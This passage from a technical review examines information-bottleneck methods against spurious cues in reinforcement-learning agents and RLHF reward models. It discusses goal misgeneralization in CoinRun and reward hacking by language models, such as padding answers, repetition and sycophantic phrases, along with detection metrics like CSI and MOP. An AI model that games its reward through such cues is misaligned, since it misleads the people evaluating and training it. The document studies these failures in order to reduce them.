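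Igl and colleagues derive the loss by treating the product of state frequency, action probability and advantage as a probability distribution. This step is only formal, because exact advantages average to zero under the policy and so cannot be normalized into probabilities. The resulting gradient is still sensible, since it is the usual policy gradient plus a term for the compression penalty. Under this definition, information is relevant if it helps choose the actions that worked well in the training levels. As in the supervised case, the loss does not depend on whether those actions will work well elsewhere.

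To deal with the noise, Igl and colleagues add selective noise injection (SNI), which makes three changes:

1. The critic uses the mean of the code instead of a random draw.
2. The policy that collects data also uses the mean.
3. The update of the actor mixes two gradients, one computed without noise and weighted by $\lambda$, the other computed with noise and weighted by $1-\lambda$.

At $\lambda = 1$, the noise does not affect learning to act. Igl and colleagues point out that the method then amounts to a penalty on the squared size of the activations, which a network can reduce by shrinking its code without discarding any information. On their main benchmark, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked better than $\lambda = 1$, so the noisy term seems to help. However, even at $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy that collects data uses a noise-free code, so the noise does not limit how much information reaches its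 actions.

### Multiroom and CoinRun

The first of their two tests, Multiroom, is a grid world in which the agent passes through one, two or three rooms, opening doors on the way, to reach a green square. Each episode has a new random layout. The combined method, IBAC-SNI, solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts, averaged over 30 training runs. The other fully trained agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

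The gap is large, but Multiroom has no separate test set, since training and evaluation both draw from the full range of layouts. An agent still has to generalize to learn at all, because it rarely sees the same state twice. The result shows that the bottleneck helped the agent learn from sparse and varied experience. It cannot show what happens when a cue stops working, because every cue that worked in training also worked in the evaluation.

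The second test uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The game generates each level from a numeric seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones.

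Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents in the main comparison used weight decay and data augmentation, which distorts the training images. Adding dropout or batch normalization, two other common regularizers that introduce noise, made the agents worse, while adding IBAC-SNI made them clearly better than the baseline. The scores appear only as curves, averaged over three training runs.

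The bottleneck did not prevent overfitting by itself. Without weight decay and data augmentation, IBAC learned faster than the alternatives, but its test performance fell as training continued. Igl and colleagues conjecture that IBAC finds more general features early on and later overfits to the training levels. That fits their argument about narrow early data, but it also suggests that the bottleneck protects against overfitting only temporarily.

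They acknowledge that greater compression "does not guarantee robustness" when the data distribution shifts, but consider robustness a reasonable assumption for most tasks because physical laws and similar mechanisms stay the same. This argument covers changes that show the agent new states without altering the mechanism, but not changes in where the reward lies. In CoinRun, moving the coin doesn't change the physics, so an agent can model the physics well and still run past the coin.

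### Raising the penalty gradually

A strong penalty at the start of training can prevent an agent from learning anything, because the encoder has to discard information before the agent has learned what is useful. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by starting with a noise-free encoder and no penalty. It then increases the penalty weight $\beta$ gradually, so that an already competent agent learns to rely on less and less of its input.

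In a maze experiment, an agent trained on three random mazes and then on a fourth. With $\beta = 0.05$, it reached a near-optimal average reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as an agent without a bottleneck. With $\beta = 0.0001$, it took about as long as the agent without one.

The most striking results come from CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The maximum reward is 200.

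| | Training range | Main test range | Extreme test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push force | 7 to 13 | 1 to 40 | 80, 160 |
| Pole length | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 1.7, 3.4, 6.8 |

The agent without a bottleneck failed at unfamiliar pole lengths, while the one with a well-tuned bottleneck coped with almost all the main test settings and scored above 195 at every extreme one. Lu and colleagues also trained agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with torso densities from 750 to 1,000 and tested them from 50 to 2,000. Both agents did worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped at most densities, especially low ones.

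These changes are far larger than those in most image benchmarks. One possible explanation is that the agent receives the physical parameters directly as part of its input but has little need for them within the narrow training range. A network without a penalty may still let them influence its actions slightly, and that influence could become large when a pole is ten times as long. A bottleneck would tend to remove it. Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee for fully informative signals describes the same kind of benefit. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

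The agent handled more of the 20 unseen CartPole settings as the penalty weight $\beta$ increased from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, but far fewer when $\beta$ increased further. Gradual annealing makes larger penalties usable, but the bottleneck can still discard information that the task needs.

### Compressing sequences and changing behavior

An agent has a way to save bits that a classifier lacks, because it can choose which states to visit. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, build a method around this fact. They replace the fixed prior of VIB with a learned model $m$, which predicts the next code from the current code and action. The agent then maximizes a modified reward,

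$$\tilde r = r + \beta\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log p(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

The bracketed term is the negative of an information penalty. The better the agent's model predicts an observation's code, the smaller the penalty. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the total penalty within a chosen limit.

Suppose a driving agent's code records only whether the road ahead is clear. With a fixed prior of 50% for each answer, each observation takes one bit. If the model correctly predicts a 99% chance that the road will be clear, the average falls to 0.08 bits. Driving where the road is usually clear therefore takes fewer bits than weaving through traffic.

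In one simulated driving task, trained agents that were allowed fewer bits of information overtook fewer cars. In another, they left a larger gap to the car in front. An agent used more bits when another car was within 15 meters, and it avoided using these extra bits by staying more than 30 meters behind.

The method also compressed much better. On a simulated walking robot with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, it earned a reward of 3,562. A VIB agent with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, earned 1,978, and other VIB agents earned about 530. The compressed agents also performed better with missing observations, heavier bodies and lower friction. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents limited to few bits will often earn less reward on the training task.

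They also prove that an agent that stops looking at its surroundings and follows its own predictions loses at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

in expected reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $C$ is the information budget for an episode in natural units. A budget of 0.02 limits the loss to 10% of the maximum. Once the budget reaches 2 natural units, or about 2.9 bits, the bound no longer says anything. At 0.3 bits per observation, that takes about ten observations if one ignores discounting.

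Predictable behavior is useful when a sensor fails, but it may not be what the designer intended. In the driving tasks, cautious behavior happened to be predictable too. In a game, running along a fixed route is more predictable than looking for an object that could be anywhere. If finding the object requires an extra bit of information, this objective favors skipping the search whenever the expected reward is smaller than the penalty for using that information.

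### Keeping what two views share

Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, use outside information to tell the agent what it can ignore. Their method alters each observation in two random ways, for example by cropping it differently, and encodes both versions. The loss for each time step is

$$-I\big(Z^{(1)};Z^{(2)}\big) + \beta\, D\big[p(z^{(1)}),\,p(z^{(2)})\big],$$

with both terms conditioned on the previous code and action. The first term rewards information that the two codes share. The second is a symmetrized KL divergence, which penalizes any difference between the two code distributions. The encoder therefore learns to drop details that appear in only one view, and it does so without knowing which actions are best.

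In one set of experiments, simulated robots performed tasks in front of natural videos. The training videos showed people arranging flowers, and the test videos came from many other categories. DRIBO earned on average 25% more reward than the second-best method, and up to 51% more. When Fan and Li removed the divergence term and kept everything else the same, performance fell substantially. This is some of the clearest evidence that a compression term, and not just a better architecture, can make an agent ignore a distraction.

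The videos play regardless of what the robot should do, so they are nuisances and not spurious cues. DRIBO can treat a cue as irrelevant only if it differs between the two views. Two slightly different crops of a CoinRun picture will usually both show the coin and the wall beside it, so nothing in the method favors one over the other. A designer could alter the wall in one of the views, but would have to know in advance that it might be a proxy.

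### New levels from the same generator

Fan and Li also tested DRIBO on Procgen, a collection of 16 games, including CoinRun, in which a program generates the levels at random. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the collection and argues that the diversity of its levels makes it suitable for testing generalization. According to *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), an agent usually trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen. The levels differ in visual design, layout and the starting positions of objects and characters.

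DRIBO scored higher than PPO in 14 of the 16 games. One of the two exceptions is DodgeBall, where PPO's score of 11.7 may be a misprint, since no other method scored above 4.7. Against IDAAC, a method that uses adversarial training to remove details specific to individual levels, DRIBO scored higher in nine games and lower in seven.

*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares IBAC-SNI with other methods on the Procgen games and reports separate scores for training and test levels. It uses the image alteration that performed best on each game's test levels for two of the competing methods. Fan and Li used most of the same alterations for DRIBO. Choosing alterations by test performance gives augmentation methods an advantage that a designer would not have in practice, just as tuning a penalty on test images does.

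An agent trained on only 200 or 500 levels can memorize that a certain background goes with a certain jump. That association is an accident of the training sample and doesn't hold in new levels, so a bottleneck that improves the score on new levels may well have removed such cues.

A cue built into the level generator, by contrast, also works in every new level. In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of both the training and test levels, so an agent that has learned to run right and avoid hazards scores the same as one that has learned to get the coin. DRIBO averaged 9.2 on CoinRun, compared with 8.5 for PPO. Since the only reward is 10 for getting the coin, DRIBO finished about 92% of the test levels and PPO about 85%. These scores don't show which goal either agent learned.

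*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by the organizers of a Procgen competition, draws a similar distinction between Procgen, which tests generalization across a distribution of tasks, and another competition, MineRL, which focused on invariance to domain shift. Lu and colleagues and Eysenbach and colleagues did test outside the training distribution, but they changed a robot's body, its sensors or the physics and left the rewarded goal where it was.

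### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right end, and then tested them with the coin at random accessible positions. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training set contained 100,000 levels, so a shortage of levels probably doesn't explain this behavior.

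Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy for the goal it was trained on. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To define it formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, a mixture of goal-seeking agents and a mixture of simple devices that respond to their immediate surroundings without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits better. In a small grid world, a path toward the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent under this definition, compared with 6.7% for a path that wandered at random after the starting position changed.

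The agents' failure rates need careful interpretation, because an agent running right will sometimes hit a moved coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. They plot the failure rates without stating them in the text, but report that agents trained only with the usual coin position missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts. That could mean that the coin has a weak influence on them. *CoinRun* (2023) gives a more skeptical explanation of a similar result, in which a standard agent did 3.63% better than expected. The agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

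When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

A small amount of variation in the training data is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on a spurious cue. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

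In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Color and shape had been equally reliable in training, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned, not from the training data alone. The same is true when an image classifier favors one of two equally predictive features.

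The actor and the critic can also learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of the coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

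This difference complicates the case for a bottleneck because IBAC passes the same code to the actor and the critic. That code could lose information about the coin because the actor doesn't need it, but keep information about the wall because the critic does.

### Would a bottleneck favor the coin?

None of the bottleneck experiments described so far moved the reward, so this question can only be answered by argument. As long as the coin lies at the right end, a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that moves right take the same actions in the same states. Their actions therefore carry the same information about the state and predict successful actions equally well, so the ideal bottleneck objective can favor one policy only through its penalty on the information in the code.

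In a hypothetical, simplified version of CoinRun, the best action is to jump when an obstacle is ahead, which happens in 25% of frames, and to run right otherwise. The coin and the end wall appear together in 10% of frames, and obstacles are equally common in frames with and without the coin and wall.

| What $Z$ keeps | $I(S;Z)$, bits | Information about the best action, bits | Information about whether the end is near, bits |
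|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Obstacle and coin | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Obstacle and end wall | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Obstacle, coin and end wall | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

If the code only has to support the choice of action, the first row is best for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Encoding the coin adds 0.47 bits without increasing the reward. To move right, the agent only needs to see obstacles, so the proxy requires as few bits as possible. In this case, compression would remove the intended signal and keep the proxy.

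If a critic reads the same code, information that the end is near becomes useful, because a reward is about to arrive. The last three rows then tie. The coin and the wall always appear together in training, so the penalty is the same whether the code represents the coin, the wall or both, and the network's inductive biases determine which it learns to detect.

The agent needs a code that retains information about the coin in order to pursue it, but such a code doesn't guarantee that the agent will go to the coin. Whenever the coin appeared in training without an obstacle ahead, the correct action was to run right. The actor therefore had no chance to learn to turn back or climb when the coin is somewhere else.

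The strongest counterargument is that trained encoders do not reach the ideal. In the supervised test by Igl and colleagues, VIB tended to favor patterns that recur across many examples. If the coin looks the same in every level while walls and backgrounds vary, a network trained to compress might more easily learn to use the coin as a sign that the end is near. The critic would then learn to value the coin, and training on its estimates might gradually influence the actor. But the critics that Langosco and colleagues examined, which had no bottleneck, learned to value the wall instead, and the actor's proxy did not depend on recognizing either object.

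Varied training changes the calculation because it makes the coin's location useful to the agent. Suppose that in 2% of levels the agent reaches a fork where the coin lies in the unusual direction. A code that records which way to go needs 0.14 bits. With a reward of 10 per coin, the code raises the expected reward by 0.2, so it is worth keeping as long as the penalty is below 1.4 units of reward per bit. If the penalty applies to the same information at a hundred successive steps, the limit falls to 0.014. Without such levels, the gain is zero, and any positive penalty would remove the information.

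Compression therefore probably needs help from another source, such as varied levels. The ACE method in *CoinRun* instead forms more than one hypothesis about what the reward was for, then uses a single bit of information to identify the correct one. Langosco and colleagues also suggest learning predictors that stay valid across different training environments, which is the idea behind IRM. A bottleneck could complement any of these by removing the remaining redundant information, but a strong one might also remove a signal that matters in only 2% of levels.

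### An experiment that would decide

A brief literature search found no experiment that puts a bottleneck into an agent and then moves the coin, though it could easily have missed one. The components for such an experiment all exist, since Igl and colleagues published code for IBAC-SNI and Langosco and colleagues published the modified games.

The experiment would train plain PPO, PPO with weight decay, and IBAC-SNI with a range of penalty weights on the same levels. In one condition, the coin would always lie at the right end. In others, a small share of levels, such as 0.5%, 1% or 2%, would have randomly placed coins. Each view of compression predicts a different result for the bottleneck agents relative to plain PPO.

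| View | Coin always at the end | A few randomly placed coins |
|---|---|---|
| Compression removes spurious cues | Collect more moved coins | Collect more moved coins |
| Compression keeps the cheapest cue | Collect no more, perhaps fewer | Collect fewer |
| Compression needs outside help | Collect about as many | Collect more, or need fewer random levels |

The experiment would have to record deaths, stuck agents and scores on ordinary new levels, as well as how often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. A penalty that made the agent clumsy would lower that last count, because the agent would die before it reached the end. The experiment would also have to compare the number of coins each agent collects with the number it would hit by accident if the coin were invisible.

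Two more tests would help explain the result. A probe trained on levels with moved coins could test whether the agent's code still contains the coin's position. Making the end wall permeable would show whether the bottleneck had replaced one proxy with another, for example by making the agent stop at the wall instead of running through it.

The experimenters would have to choose the penalty weight on levels like those in training, not on levels with moved coins. Levels are easy to generate, so the main difficulty would be repeating the training enough times. With three runs per method, as in the original CoinRun comparison, a modest difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

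## Bottlenecks in reward models for language models

In CoinRun, the game's own code awards the reward. Nobody can write such code for a good answer to an open-ended question, so developers of language models train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Human raters compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response $x$ a score $r(x)$, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula,

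$$P(\text{raters choose } x^w \text{ over } x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w)-r(x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that raters choose the higher-scoring response. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to write responses with high scores. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets the language model exploit any cue the reward model has picked up. If every token (a word or part of a word) adds 0.001 to the score, 1,000 tokens of padding add one point. The score can then keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

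### How InfoRM works

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attribute much reward hacking to reward models that rely on features unrelated to what people want. They add a variational bottleneck to filter such features out. Their reward model scores a response in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a hidden vector.
2. A linear layer acts as a VIB encoder and turns this vector into a noisy code $z$.
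3. A small network $g$ turns the code into a single score.

An ordinary reward model computes the score directly from the hidden vector. For a pair in which raters chose $x^w$ over $x^l$, InfoRM's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z^w)-g(z^l)\big) + \beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x^w)\,\|\,r(z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x^l)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big),$$

where $r(z)$ is a standard Gaussian prior. This is the VIB loss with a comparison in place of a label, and each response adds its own penalty. The best results came from a code of 128 coordinates and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

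The derivation starts from the same kind of objective as Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z\mid Y)$. Miao and colleagues then replace the conditional term with the larger $I(X;Z)$ and bound it using the fixed prior. The penalty therefore also applies to information about what people prefer.

The first test of InfoRM was a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labeled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model with 1.4 billion parameters trained against the smaller models. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when 25% of the labels were flipped.

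Random label flips test resistance to noise, not to a spurious cue. The gold model also learned from preference data, so it too may favor long answers. In that case, the simulation would count longer answers as an improvement.

In the second set of experiments, the reward models learned from real preferences, and GPT-4 compared the final answers. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the InfoRM-trained model in 54.5% of cases and those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.0%. The rest were ties. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty that discourages the language model from drifting from its starting point. Adding one to the ordinary method narrowed the gap to 49.0% against 19.5%. On AlpacaFarm, a more general set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM about as often as WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models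 (30.3% against 29.2%).

On the helpfulness data, the reward model predicted held-out human choices with 73.72% accuracy with the bottleneck and 73.62% without it, so the bottleneck barely changed accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which is outside the training distribution, the bottleneck raised accuracy from 40.63% to 46.87%.

### Outliers as a sign of reward hacking

Miao and colleagues also used the bottleneck's code to detect reward hacking. They plotted the codes of answers from before and after reinforcement learning and asked GPT-4 to mark answers as hacked if they were overly cautious, missed the user's intent or were repetitive. Most of the marked answers had codes far from those of the answers from before reinforcement learning.

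The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) turns this pattern into a number. A clustering algorithm groups the codes of the new answers, and the index adds up the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest original answer, weighted by the number of answers in the cluster:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 5, the index is $9 + 50 = 59$, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change up to that point. They checked the pattern on 16 datasets and found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden space were not a reliable sign of hacking.

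The index can only detect answers with unusual codes. If a padded answer has the same code as a detailed and helpful one, it gets the same high score and isn't an outlier. GPT-4's checklist also mostly covers fairly obvious failures, so the agreement between outliers and marked answers gives little evidence about subtler kinds of hacking.

### Penalizing outliers during training

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend the method by measuring outliers with the Mahalanobis distance,

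$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original answers' codes. Suppose the code has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 along the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift along the second gives a distance of 5, because original answers hardly vary in that direction.

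The new regularizer, information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL), subtracts this distance from the reward, so the language model maximizes $r(x) - \gamma D(z)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, whereas IBL allows any wording whose code stays close to the codes of the original answers.

A second justification comes from pessimistic reinforcement learning, which judges an action by the worst reward consistent with the data. Suppose the true reward is a linear function $\theta^\top z$ of the code, and the preference data show only that $\theta$ lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$, with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta) \le B$. The lowest reward that $z$ could have is then

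$$\hat\theta^\top z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

If the codes have mean zero, the second term is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance. The proof assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the starting model. But in the experiments, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the preference pairs came from Anthropic's dataset. Two responses to the same prompt are hardly independent either.

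The same distance can be used to replace CSI with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of new answers that lie beyond a cutoff distance. If the original codes follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, so the cutoff can be set where only 1% of the original codes would lie farther out. For 128 coordinates, the cutoff is about 13.0, compared with a typical distance of 11.3. Miao and colleagues report that MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared.

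They tested the methods on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The baselines were an ordinary reward model with and without the KL penalty, three kinds of reward model ensemble, and WARM. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses as judged by GPT-4, and the rest were ties.

| Language model | InfoRM against ordinary, helpfulness | InfoRM against ordinary with KL, helpfulness | InfoRM against ordinary with KL, harmlessness | InfoRM with IBL against ordinary with KL, harmlessness |
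|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5–13.9 | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5–20.1 | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5–8.6 | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1–13.4 | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |

InfoRM won clearly on helpfulness. On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, InfoRM alone lost to the ordinary method with a KL penalty for two of the four models, but InfoRM with IBL won for all four. The most direct test of IBL compares it with the KL penalty when each is added to InfoRM. In that test, IBL's wins exceeded its losses by 34 to 46 percentage points on helpfulness but by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness.

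The 2025 paper also describes an experiment with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts. Its figures for InfoRM are nearly identical to those in the 2024 paper, so they are probably the same measurements and not a replication.

### What shorter answers show

Both papers report that language models trained with InfoRM write shorter answers, and offer this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. Miao and colleagues argue that raters like detailed answers, which tend to be longer, but that length itself is irrelevant to preference. The 2024 paper compares lengths on about a dozen datasets. The 2025 paper does so for Llama2-7B on two datasets and finds that IBL shortens the answers further. Both plot the lengths as curves without stating them in the text.

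If detail fully explains why raters prefer long answers, length adds no further information about their preferences, like the landscape behind the cows, and the bottleneck penalty favors dropping it. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, write that human raters disproportionately favor longer outputs. If raters favor length for its own sake, detail only partly explains their preferences, and an ideal bottleneck keeps length unless the penalty is large enough.

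Removing a stronger cue takes a larger penalty. In Zhao and colleagues' test set, which comes from Anthropic's dataset, the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so knowing which response is longer gives only 0.019 bits of information about the choice. If length were the only available feature, the learning threshold of Wu and colleagues implies that an ideal bottleneck would discard this information for any $\beta$ above $(1 - 2\times0.42)^2 \approx 0.026$. InfoRM's best setting was $\beta = 0.1$, so it may have dropped length because the cue was weak, not because it was irrelevant. If raters chose the longer response 70% of the time, the threshold would be 0.16, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would be too small. This calculation is rough because it leaves out how much longer one response is and what other features reveal.

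Answers can also become shorter even if the reward model's length bias hasn't changed. Repetition is one form of reward hacking, so a reward model that prevents it will shorten answers even if it still favors longer answers among the sensible ones. A weak training signal would have a similar effect, because a language model that barely changes keeps writing answers of roughly its original length. IBL is designed to keep answers close to the original ones, so the further shortening is not surprising.

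Miao and colleagues' results suggest that InfoRM provides a useful training signal. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM-trained model beat its starting point by 57.0% to 16.0%. It also beat models trained with ordinary reward models at three learning rates and five KL penalty strengths, so gentler training with those reward models did not produce the same benefit. Zhao and colleagues describe a length bias in language models that act as judges, including GPT models. That bias would have counted against InfoRM's shorter answers, which makes the wins more credible.

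None of this separates length from quality. Showing less length bias at equal quality would require scoring answers with the same content but different lengths, or comparing two language models at the same average length.

### Telling the reward model what to ignore

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, since nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method, DIR, names the bias. The designer labels every training pair with an attribute $B$, such as whether the chosen response is longer, and the method maximizes

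$$I(\hat Y;X) - \lambda\, I(\hat Y;B),$$

where $X$ is the prompt with both responses and $\hat Y$ is the reward model's prediction of which one raters prefer. The first term leads to the ordinary preference loss. For the second, a small classifier tries to predict $B$ from the difference between the two responses' hidden vectors. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for the correct attributes minus its average for attributes taken at random from the batch. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. The penalty is a reliable upper bound on the information only if the classifier is good enough.

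The designer must know the bias in advance and be able to label it. Length is easy to label, but flattery may require human judgment. Removing all information about an attribute can also remove useful information. Suppose the raters' choices are always right and the better response is longer in 58% of pairs. A prediction that is independent of length agrees with "longer is better" only 50% of the time, so it must be wrong in at least 8% of pairs. The weight $\lambda$ has to balance this loss of accuracy against the remaining bias.

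Zhao and colleagues instead fit the length bias directly, using a method called FiMi-RM:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only the length of a response to produce a curve that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
3. Train the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve. Alternate between the second and third steps every eight updates.

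Their curves rise steeply for short responses, then flatten, and sometimes fall slightly for very long ones. A penalty proportional to length would not fit this shape. FiMi-RM needs no label for each pair, but the designer must know that length is the problem. The method treats the whole curve as bias, and it removes only the average relationship between length and reward. If the reward rose with length for essay questions and fell equally for factual ones, the combined curve could be flat, and the penalty would have nothing to remove.

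Zhao and colleagues report lower accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer and higher accuracy where it is shorter, as one would expect if the method works. Overall accuracy fell slightly. They compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a linear length penalty and ODIN, which gives length and quality separate outputs, but not with InfoRM.

### InfoRM as a baseline in another group's experiments

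Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, compared their method with InfoRM. Their measurements are independent of InfoRM's developers but come from the developers of a competing method.

In the length experiment, DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest value among the methods compared. The reduction is modest, and some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate if longer answers are sometimes better. In the training data, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707), so the ordinary model's preference for length cannot come simply from chosen responses being longer on average.

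Li and colleagues then trained language models against each reward model and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The table gives average accuracy.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83% | 62.80% | 66.20% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68% | 55.34% | 59.25% |

About three quarters of DIR's gain in the first row comes from a single trivia benchmark. In the same row, InfoRM changed the language model's scores by an average of only 0.9 points per benchmark, compared with 3.7 to 7.5 points for the other methods. It also changed the second model's scores least, but by a small margin. This looks like the weak training signal that could by itself explain shorter answers. It may also reflect how Li and colleagues set up InfoRM, since a penalty weight that suits one dataset can be too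 strong for another.

On a set of difficult prompts, DIR's language model produced answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original Llama3.1 model. A Qwen model, acting as judge, gave it a 54.3% win rate against the original. This is better evidence than length alone, because the shorter answers were no worse, at least according to that judge.

The test that comes closest to using a controlled spurious cue is one of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in some of the training pairs and varied how often that response was the chosen one. They measured accuracy on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. The table covers the setting where 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase. Each cell gives the accuracy without the phrase, then with it.

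| How often the phrase was in the chosen response | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3%, 90.7% | 89.5%, 91.9% | 88.0%, 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3%, 85.3% | 86.3%, 87.5% | 86.2%, 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4%, 79.7% | 86.4%, 84.0% | 87.2%, 86.2% |

In the last row, where the phrase was a misleading sign of quality, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points, InfoRM lost 2.4 and DIR lost 1.0. The bottleneck therefore removed much of the harm without anyone naming the cue, and DIR removed more.

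Li and colleagues conclude that DIR is the most robust because it usually has the highest accuracy. But in the first row, the phrase marked bad responses during training, so a model that relied on it would do better on the altered pairs. A model that ignores the phrase should have the same accuracy with and without it. Across all nine settings, the two accuracies differed by an average of 3.5 points for the ordinary model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. By that measure, InfoRM relied on the phrase least, although differences of a point or two could be noise.

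InfoRM's success here is consistent with the rule that the stronger cue survives. The phrase alone would identify the chosen response in at most 70% of the pairs that contained it, while the ordinary model was right on 82% to 87% of unaltered pairs, so the content of the responses was the stronger cue throughout. A harder test would put the phrase in the chosen response 95% of the time, so that it predicted the training labels better than the content did.
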